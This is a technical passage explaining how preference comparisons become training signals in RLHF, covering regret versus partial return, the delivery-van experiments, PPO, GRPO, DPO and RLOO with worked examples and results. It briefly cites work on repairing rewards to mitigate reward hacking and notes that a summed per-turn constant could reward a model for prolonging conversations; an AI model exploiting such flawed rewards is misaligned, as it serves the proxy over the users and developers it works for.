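Luck also affects these measures differently. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, and its regret is the same whether or not the ticket wins, because $Q^*$ averages over the possible outcomes. Partial return, bootstrapped return and the simplified formula for regret all give a winning ticket a better score than a losing one. The simplified formula therefore applies only when each action has one possible result. Some later work treats that formula as a separate score, the *change in expected return*.

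### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

If people judge by regret, their comparisons are enough to find the best policies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves this for a judge who compares every pair of clips of a given length an unlimited number of times and picks the one with lower regret more than half the time. Clips with only optimal actions have a regret of 0 and rank highest, so the comparisons reveal which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that fits the comparisons must therefore have the same optimal actions. Unlike methods that infer reward gaps from people's judging errors, this method works even if the judge never errs.

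Partial return has no such guarantee. If the judge makes no errors, the comparisons can fail to identify the best action, as in the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble. A judge who goes by regret would resolve that case, but would have to prefer both outcomes of a worthwhile gamble, including the loss, to the safe result, which is a lot to ask of people.

The problem also arises without any chance events. Suppose an agent can quit at once for a reward of −10, or finish properly in two steps with a reward of −3 each. Finishing is better because its total is −6. An error-free judge who compares single steps by their rewards will prefer either finishing step to quitting. But the judge would give the same answers if each step had a reward of −8, and then quitting would be better because finishing would total −16. Clips of two steps would solve this case, but not one where finishing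 takes three steps. For any fixed clip length, some task has a path too long for a clip to cover.

Comparisons of single-step clips also give no information about how much the judge discounts later rewards, because only one reward counts in each clip. This information matters because the discount can change which policy is best.

### What people did in a delivery game

These proofs concern ideal judges. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests which score real people follow. The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, while coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. The researchers excluded 58 people who had misunderstood the rules and 35 who had at some point preferred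 hitting a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences between three-step clips.

The researchers measured fit by the average log loss, which was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. This means that partial return typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 54%, and regret gave it about 56%. Regret fits better, but neither score predicts individual choices well. Allowing for a constant share of random answers, which Christiano and colleagues had set at 10%, improved neither fit. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

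A more flexible formula gave separate weights to the value of the start state, the rewards in the clip and the value of the end state. With the weight on the rewards set to 1, the best-fitting weights were −0.53 for the start state and 0.94 for the end state. Partial return would require weights of 0 and 0, regret −1 and 1, and bootstrapped return 0 and 1. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards in it. Their weight on the start state was about halfway between those for regret and bootstrapped return.

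The choice of score mattered most when data were scarce. The researchers divided the preferences into training sets of different sizes, fitted reward functions under each score and computed the best policy for each function. With about 180 preferences or more, both scores always led to a nearly optimal policy. With 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to one more often than partial return did. These figures include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to help partial return. With the first batch alone, partial return always led to policies that performed worse than moving at random.

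Another test used 100 randomly generated versions of the game. A program supplied the preferences, based on the same score the learner assumed, either regret or partial return. With 30 comparisons, the learner found a nearly optimal policy in 83 versions using regret and in 73 using partial return. With 3,000 comparisons, it did so in 96 and 91 versions, respectively.

However, regret is harder to use. Computing it requires the value of the best policy under a reward function that is still being learned, so each change to the reward means solving the task again. The researchers avoided this by approximating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance. Their reward function had only six features, and it isn't clear how well this approach would work for a large neural network.

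### Judges with wrong beliefs

The regret model also assumes that the judge knows how the task works. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure on the right as quickly as possible. A judge who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left makes the robot reappear on the right will prefer a clip of it moving left, toward the edge. If a learning algorithm uses the grid's real rules and assumes that the judge does too, it can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, and it then sends the robot there.

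Bootstrapped return avoids this by fitting two functions, $r$ for what the judge wants and $V$ for what the judge expects. $V$ captures the mistaken belief by giving the left edge a high value, while $r$ keeps the reward at the treasure. Similarly, a chess player may prefer positions where the opponent has lost a queen only because those positions make winning more likely.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The judge's real goal must be a sum of rewards, and the judge must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The proof also requires that the long-run behavior of that imagined future not depend on where it starts. Some pair $r$ and $V$ then reproduces every preference between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair ranks complete futures correctly.

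Learning two functions takes many comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges with the same goal on a grid of 25 cells, one of whom believed the grid wraps around. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the judge's expectations then cancel out.

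The method also works if people judge by partial return, since $V$ can be 0 everywhere. If they judge by regret, it works only when their beliefs about the task are correct.

Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 robotics results as evidence that people anticipate future rewards. Reward models trained on 1,400 labels led to slightly better behavior than the true reward did, perhaps because the models gave credit to actions that usually come before a high reward. But a program produced those labels by adding up the rewards inside each clip, so they can't show that people look ahead, and the delivery game is better evidence that they do.

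### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why methods that assume people judge by partial return work so well, even if people don't. The usual training procedure finds a function $g(s, a)$ whose sums over clips predict people's choices. If people judge by partial return, $g$ approximates the reward, but if they judge by regret, the same procedure finds the optimal advantage $A^*(s, a)$, which the developer then mistakenly uses as a reward.

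In the toy task, a step done well has a true reward of 1 and an optimal advantage of 0, while a step done badly has a true reward of 0 and an optimal advantage of −1. An agent that maximizes the sum of either quantity does every step well.

Knox and colleagues prove that the mistake is harmless whenever the best action in every state scores exactly 0, as it does for a true optimal advantage. The best possible total from any state is then 0, so the agent gains nothing by accepting a lower score now to get a higher one later. It can take the highest-scoring action each time, whatever the discount. Learning can even become easier, because an action's immediate score already includes its consequences. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

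A fitted function is only approximately right, so its best score in a state may be slightly above or below 0. These errors matter if the agent can revisit states. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can collect points forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to finish, even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues compared this use of $g$ as a reward with taking the action with the highest $g$, over 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75 runs, so on these grids the mistake usually did no damage. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which method would do better. Taking the action with the highest $g$ avoids the loop problem and needs no further reinforcement learning.

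The same reasoning leads to a different interpretation of chatbot training. The usual bandit setup treats each reply as a separate task, even within a longer conversation. If the score is a reward, this ignores everything that happens after the reply. But if the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so picking the best reply each time is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. Which one is right depends on whether labelers consider the rest of the conversation, and the delivery van experiments can't show whether they do.

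### A constant that comparisons can miss

Comparisons can't determine the absolute level of scores. When clips are of equal length, they can't determine the absolute level of the reward for each step either, because adding a constant to every step changes the total reward of both clips by the same amount.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't matter if all attempts have the same number of steps, but it can reverse the goal if attempts can end early. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a target. A direct route of three steps has a return of −3 and a detour of five steps has −5, so the direct route is better. If 2 points are added to every step, the returns become 3 and 5, so the detour is better and never reaching the target is best of all. The change doesn't affect which of two equal-length clips has the higher return. Comparing clips by regret avoids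 this problem, because the change alters which actions are optimal and therefore which clips have a regret of 0.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all episodes the same length. When a simulated robot fell over, for example, the episode continued and the robot received a penalty. They did this for another reason: ending the episode early would have given the agent a hint about the task.

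Another remedy is to let clips run past the end of an attempt and fix the reward at 0 for every step after it. A clip that reaches the target after one step then has a partial return of −1, and a clip that takes three steps has −3. The difference depends on the constant, so comparisons can reveal the constant. The second batch of data in the delivery game included pairs like these. Knox and colleagues found that such clips moved the best scores in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. They warn that a bias toward or against finishing often remains.

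Comparing finished attempts of different lengths works for the same reason. In the robot example, the direct route scores 2 points more than the detour under the true reward and 2 points less under the shifted one, so one reliable comparison between them rules out the shift. For a language model that writes one answer and stops, adding a constant to every answer's score is harmless because each attempt receives it once. But if a developer summed such scores over many turns of a conversation, the constant could reward the model for keeping the user talking.

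### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

Developers can try to make people's judgments fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested several ways to do this in the delivery game (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025). Each experiment had a control group and separate groups that the researchers steered toward partial return or regret.

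| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score of each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to compute the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, small | Not significant |

Showing the scores requires the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people's preferences can be influenced. Training people is more practical, but they find regret tiring to compute. The researchers suspect this is why the training didn't carry over to a new game. There was also less room for improvement, since people in the control group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

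Changing the question is the easiest option. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's preferences toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how closely their preferences followed regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people toward the change in expected return. That wording significantly increased agreement with regret instead, so a developer should test a new question before relying on it.

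Getting people's judgments to agree more closely with a score didn't always produce better policies. When people had learned to judge by partial return in the original game, the resulting reward functions did worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the missing information described above: people judged exactly as the model assumed, but their judgments didn't determine the best policy. In most of the other experiments, steering improved the learned rewards. The evidence is weaker than the number of labels suggests, because the groups were small and the significance tests compared individual labels, even though each person gave dozens.

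### What finished attempts settle, and what they cost

For finished attempts, the choice between these scores often doesn't matter. Suppose two attempts start in the same state, actions have deterministic results, and no reward follows the end. The end states then have a value of 0, and the regret of each attempt is $V^*(s_1) - R(\tau)$. Both attempts have the same $V^*(s_1)$, so the difference in regret is the difference in return with its sign reversed. Bootstrapped return also reduces to the return, provided the judge understands that the attempt is over.

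Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the exchange ends there, because both start from the prompt and adding a given token to a text always produces the same result. If the conversation continues, the labeler may also consider where each answer leads, and the scores can differ again.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose whole trajectories for this reason. They used a program to generate preference labels from the sum of rewards, and wanted labels that real people might plausibly give. Using whole trajectories made credit assignment harder. The trajectories ranged from 100 steps in a small grid world to 5,760 in a simulation of insulin treatment, where a single preference covers 11,520 steps, compared with six for a preference between two three-step clips. They suspect that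 this made their results noisier, though they didn't test it by repeating the same tasks with shorter clips.

Short clips can avoid the ambiguity too if both start in the same state and end in the same state. The values of those states then cancel, so the comparison depends only on the rewards in between. Such pairs are easy to find on a grid, where any two routes between the same two cells qualify. They don't exist in text, because the state is everything written so far and different passages always lead to different states. A labeler comparing unfinished answers is therefore always partly judging how they might continue.

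## Turning one final verdict into an update for every step

A judge who sees finished attempts doesn't have to guess what comes next, but gives only one verdict on the whole sequence. The training algorithm still has to determine whether to make each action in that sequence more or less likely.

### A late reward is correct on average but noisy

*Policy gradient* methods change a policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return:

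$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The formula weights this direction by the return, so the update strengthens every action in a good attempt more than those in a bad one. Because the formula uses only the total reward, a terminal reward gives exactly the same gradient as step rewards that add up to the same total. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates this gradient by sampling attempts, and the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average equals the true gradient.

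The toy task shows how averaging recovers the credit for a step that nobody scored. Suppose the coin-flipping policy attempts the task, and a checker reports the total at the end. Subtracting the average return, 1.5, from every return helps. A constant subtracted this way is called a *baseline*, and it doesn't change the expected gradient, because pushes toward and away from an action cancel on average when they all have the same weight.

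When the policy does the third step well, the other two steps contribute 0, 1, 1 or 2, so the return minus the baseline is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, which averages +0.5. When the policy does the third step badly, the average is −0.5. These are the same advantages that step-by-step rewards gave.

A single attempt can still reinforce a bad action. An attempt with two good steps followed by a bad one has a return of 2, so all three actions get a weight of +0.5, including the bad one. Each of the other steps adds a coin flip with a variance of 1/4, so the signal for one step carries noise with a variance of $(H-1)/4$. This variance is 0.5 in the three-step task and 25 in a task with 101 steps. In the longer task, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, while doing the step well instead of badly still changes the signal by only 1.

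Step rewards would remove some of this noise. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm can leave them out, which reduces the variance for step $t$ to $(H-t)/4$ and halves it on average across steps. A terminal reward combines all the steps into one number, so the algorithm has to estimate the earlier steps' share before subtracting it.

### What a comparison adds to the noise

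Suppose the checker now only compares the attempt with a second one by the same coin-flipping policy, instead of reporting the total. Its comparisons are always correct. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half.

If the first step goes well, five coin flips remain, two in the attempt and three in its opponent. Of the 32 equally likely results, 16 are wins, 10 are ties and 6 are losses, so the attempt scores 66% on average, counting a tie as half a win. If the first step goes badly, it scores 34%. With 101 steps, the figures are about 53% and 47%. With $H$ steps, the gap between the two scores is close to $1/\sqrt{\pi H}$ (where $\pi$ is the number 3.14), so making the task 100 times longer makes the gap 10 times smaller.

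Part of that decline comes from the feedback arriving late rather than from the comparison. With 101 steps, the return separates a good first step from a bad one by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, while the comparison separates them by about 0.12. A perfect judge who only compares therefore loses a little under half of the signal left in the return.

The comparison also changes the goal from expected return to win rate against that opponent. The gradient estimate is unbiased for the win rate, but a policy can raise its win rate without raising its expected return. In the toy task, doing any step well improves both.

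### PPO spreads the score with a value function

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early RLHF, including InstructGPT. It tries to reduce the noise by predicting, partway through an answer, how well the answer will turn out. Training works as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it.
2. The score becomes the reward of the last token. Every token also receives $-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$, a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the model before this training.
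3. A value network predicts, from each partial answer, the total reward still to come.
4. The algorithm compares successive predictions to get an advantage for each token.
5. It makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, often several times on the same answers. A limit called *clipping* removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, such as 20%.
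6. It trains the value network on the totals that actually followed.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a token that the reference model gives a 20% chance and the policy a 40% chance receives a penalty of 0.07. Every token gets its own penalty, but the penalty measures only how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. All the information about quality arrives at the last token.

The fourth step does the spreading. The algorithm first computes how much each token changed the outlook:

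$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then adds up these changes from the current token onward, shrinking each later one by another factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change in the prediction counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward from this token onward minus the prediction $V(s_t)$.

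Suppose the three steps of an attempt at the toy task are good, bad and good, and the attempt receives its 2 points at the end, with no drift penalty. An accurate value function predicts 1.5 at the start, 2 after the first good step and 1.5 after the bad one. An untrained one might predict 1.5 every time.

| Value function | $\lambda$ | Step 1 (well) | Step 2 (badly) | Step 3 (well) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
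| Accurate | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Accurate | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Always 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Always 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

When $\lambda = 0$ and the value function is accurate, every step gets exactly the right credit from a single attempt, even though the reward comes at the end. If the value function is poor, the last step gets all the credit, and more attempts won't help until the value function improves. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the right credit on average in both cases, but the credit is noisier.

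So the method depends on how good the value network is. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that scoring only the last token may make it harder to train a value function that is accurate at every token. The value network is also usually about as large as the policy. Lambert counts it as a fourth model, alongside the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether relying on the value network's predictions helps. They trained a Llama model with seven billion parameters on dialogue, using $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, so in this setting the value network's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have. They argue that the noise is manageable because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. Clipping affected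 less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

### GRPO gives every token the same credit

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without a value network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and a checker or reward model scores each one. The advantage of answer $i$ is its score relative to the group, and every token in the answer receives that advantage:

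$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers get scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer is weighted by that answer's advantage, so the update makes any pointless detour in the correct answer more likely, and makes a correct setup less likely if it came before a mistake in a wrong answer.

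*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers in its group. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets 2.65, while each of seven correct answers gets 0.38. Rare successes therefore have a large influence, which is useful if the model found a good method and harmful if it guessed.

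If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the drift penalty, if there is one, then affects the policy. Identical scores are common on hard prompts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups have identical scores.

Developers can discard groups whose answers all get the same verdict, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does with a variant of GRPO called DAPO, or they can try to avoid generating such groups. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, mostly selected prompts whose predicted success rate was closest to 50%. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy on math problems by 1.7 percentage points for one small model and 0.8 for another. Ordinary GRPO with twice the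 initial learning rate came within half a percentage point of these gains, so part of the benefit probably came from faster learning.

GRPO suits reward models trained on comparisons because subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary constant that such a model adds to its scores for each prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the absolute size of the gaps between scores. With two answers per prompt, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 10, so GRPO turns any reward back into a comparison. Larger groups keep the relative sizes of the gaps within each prompt, but gaps on different prompts still can't be compared.

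### DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the usual RLHF objective with its drift penalty. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

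The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and one scores 1 point more than the other. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance if $\beta = 1$ and an 88% chance if $\beta = 0.5$.

Solving the formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

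Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. A developer can therefore insert the policy's own *log-ratios* into the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

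Training the policy then works like training a reward model. It requires labeled pairs of answers, but not a value network or generating new answers during training.

The gradient makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's implied ranking is. At the start, both log-ratios are 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 0.88 when it trails by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

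The loss depends only on the gap, so training can lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls further. Rafailov and colleagues explain in *From r to Q* why this is common. Developers often first train the reference model to imitate the chosen answers. The average log-ratio of such answers must then become negative whenever the policy moves away from the reference. Some of the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

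DPO also requires more of the policy network. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage RLHF, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true score but the policy network can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the limitation is in the reward model instead, DPO has the advantage. They expect the policy to be the more limited of the two when both networks are the same size. A reward model only has to score complete answers, while the policy has to represent the consequences of every token.

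### How a log-ratio can measure a step

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. *From r to Q* shows that each term has its own meaning.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$ onward, counting both rewards and drift penalties. At each state, the policy has to choose a token, which earns $r(s_t, a_t)$ immediately and leads to a state worth $V^*(s_{t+1})$. This is the same problem that DPO solves for whole answers, with one token in place of the answer. The solution therefore has the same form:

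$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,e^{\left(r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\right)/\beta}$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ does the job of $\beta \log Z(x)$. Taking logarithms gives the identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right side is the token's advantage. Over a complete answer, these advantages sum to the return minus $V^*(s_1)$. The $V^*(s_1)$ term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

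In the toy task, suppose the reference policy is the coin-flipper and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then does each step well 73% of the time. The log-ratio of a good step is $\ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$, and that of a bad step is $\ln(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$. These numbers are the same whether the checker rewards each step as it happens or reports the total after the third one. An optimal policy's log-ratios therefore give credit to each step even if the reward came only at the end.

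The two kinds of reward give the same result because they differ only by *potential-based shaping*, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each step's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is 0 at the end. Over a whole attempt, the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$. This sum is the same for every attempt from the same start, so shaping changes neither the ranking of those attempts nor the best policy, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. If $\Phi$ is the number of steps done well so far, shaping turns the terminal reward into the step rewards. The log-ratio is another shaped version of the same reward, with $V^*$ as the potential.

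Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward in this way, up to shaping, if both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. This also means that we can't tell from preferences which shaped version is the true reward, but that doesn't matter for choosing actions.

### Many ways to split the credit fit the same comparison

The identity describes the optimal policy, but training on a limited set of comparisons may not find that policy, because each comparison constrains only the difference between two sums.

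Suppose one attempt at the toy task goes well, well, badly and another goes badly, badly, well. Their returns differ by 1, and judges prefer the better attempt 73% of the time. Take a policy with a separate probability for each step, with the coin-flipper as the reference and $\beta = 1$. DPO's loss on this pair is lowest when the two sums of log-ratios differ by 1. Very different policies meet that condition:

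| Chance of doing steps 1, 2 and 3 well | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 73%, 73%, 73% | 2.19 |
| 73%, 50%, 50% | 1.73 |
| 58%, 58%, 42% | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 27% | 1.27 |

The first policy is the best and the last is worse than flipping coins, but the comparison can't distinguish them. Gradient descent from the coin-flipping policy leads to the third policy. DPO pushes up the probability of every action in the chosen attempt with the same weight and pushes down the probability of every action in the rejected one, so the policy learns to do the third step badly. DPO's updates resemble GRPO's in this respect. The exception is tokens in an opening that both answers share, where the two pushes cancel.

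Comparing other pairs would correct the mistake. In the toy task, enough comparisons among all eight attempts would determine the probability of each step, since the probabilities of all the attempts must add up to 1. But a prompt in a preference dataset usually comes with only one pair out of a vast number of possible answers, so anything the model learns about a single token must come from generalizing across prompts.

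The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors into a correct summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. The example was hand-picked, and the researchers call the finding qualitative.

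They also used the log-ratios to guide a search that extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most promising. Keeping five improved the win rate by 10–15%, which suggests that the running totals carry useful information before the answer is complete. This evidence is indirect, because this kind of search can also help models without preference training. When the search kept more than five, answers became extremely long and the win rate fell.

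Other work found that log-ratios can follow features unrelated to quality. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO greatly changed the probabilities of a small share of tokens, and the probability of the marker that ends an answer fell the most. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) weighted tokens partly by the size of their log-ratios. Only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end. Their method raised one Llama model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 41% to 51%, but the model's score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

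Singh and colleagues tested a log-ratio directly as a token reward on math problems with verifiable answers. They isolated the part of the resulting update that varies between tokens in the same answer, and compared it with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The average cosine similarity was −0.01, so the log-ratio was no better than chance at assigning credit. A reward based on sampled continuations had a similarity of 0.84. Log-ratios from a model trained on human preferences could behave differently.

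Razin, Lin and colleagues offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They trained ordinary reward models and log-ratio models on the same preferences. The log-ratio models were less accurate than the ordinary ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better on new subjects such as math and code. Raising an answer's log-ratio may leave the log-ratio of a paraphrase unchanged, and can even lower it.

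A model can also rank answers correctly without being able to write them. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The log-ratio model identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no correct routes. So a developer who checks only how often a DPO model ranks the chosen answer higher may miss that the answers it writes have hardly improved.

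### The objection that this is not really reinforcement learning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual setup has lost what makes reinforcement learning distinctive because of two assumptions. The state consists only of the actions taken so far, and the final reward is split equally among all tokens. Under these assumptions, writing an answer is a bandit problem.

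They show that when rewards are only right or wrong, with no drift penalty and no active clipping, GRPO's update pushes the model toward its correct answers with one weight and away from its wrong answers with another. They call a simplified version with equal weights *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*. The model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method leaves out prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Another variant trains only on the correct answers.

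| Model and task (accuracy, %) | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, grade-school math | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, grade-school math | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, grade-school math | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
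| Qwen3-8B, grade-school math | 92.1 | 91.5 | Not reported |

GRPO's weights depend on how many answers in the group are correct, and the simplified method drops that adjustment. The results on grade-school math support the claim that the simplified method does about as well as GRPO. The claim holds less well on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. GRPO leads there by 5.5 points with the larger Qwen2.5 model.

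The training that Samineni and colleagues call "supervised" in their conclusion is REINFORCE with weights of +1 and −1. The model generates its own examples, which change as it learns, and training also pushes it away from failures. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, imitates a fixed set of examples. Samineni and colleagues attribute the method's value to this exploration and filtering. Their main point is that the method doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

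Giving every action the same weight is less of a flaw than it seems because, as in the toy task, the gradient is still correct on average, even though the actions contributed unequally. The gradient of a whole answer's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a GRPO update multiplies each answer's sum by a single number. Treating the answer as one action or as 500 actions therefore gives the same update, unless something such as a value network distinguishes between the tokens.

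Samineni and colleagues' criticism of how GRPO handles answer length is stronger. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000. This favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under both GRPO and fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers, but not when the model trained only on correct ones. Samineni and colleagues conclude that longer answers don't necessarily show better reasoning. They blame the combination of equal credit and division by length, but only the division biases the gradient. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

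Not everyone considers the bandit description a criticism. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that all the randomness in text generation comes from the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) says that treating the whole output as one decision is often more appropriate when the reward arrives only at the end. The description fits less well when a model calls tools or talks to a user over several turns, because events outside the model then affect its next input.

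A year before the objection appeared, Ahmadian and colleagues made the same observation about RLHF and recommended using it. They treated each answer as a single action and trained with REINFORCE, using the average of past rewards as the baseline. They also tested *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), in which the baseline for each answer is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. These are proportional to GRPO's advantages, but RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so larger gaps between scores still produce larger gaps between weights.

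They compared the methods on summaries and on dialogue. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answer beat a reference answer.

| Method | What counts as an action | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
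| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | Not applicable | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

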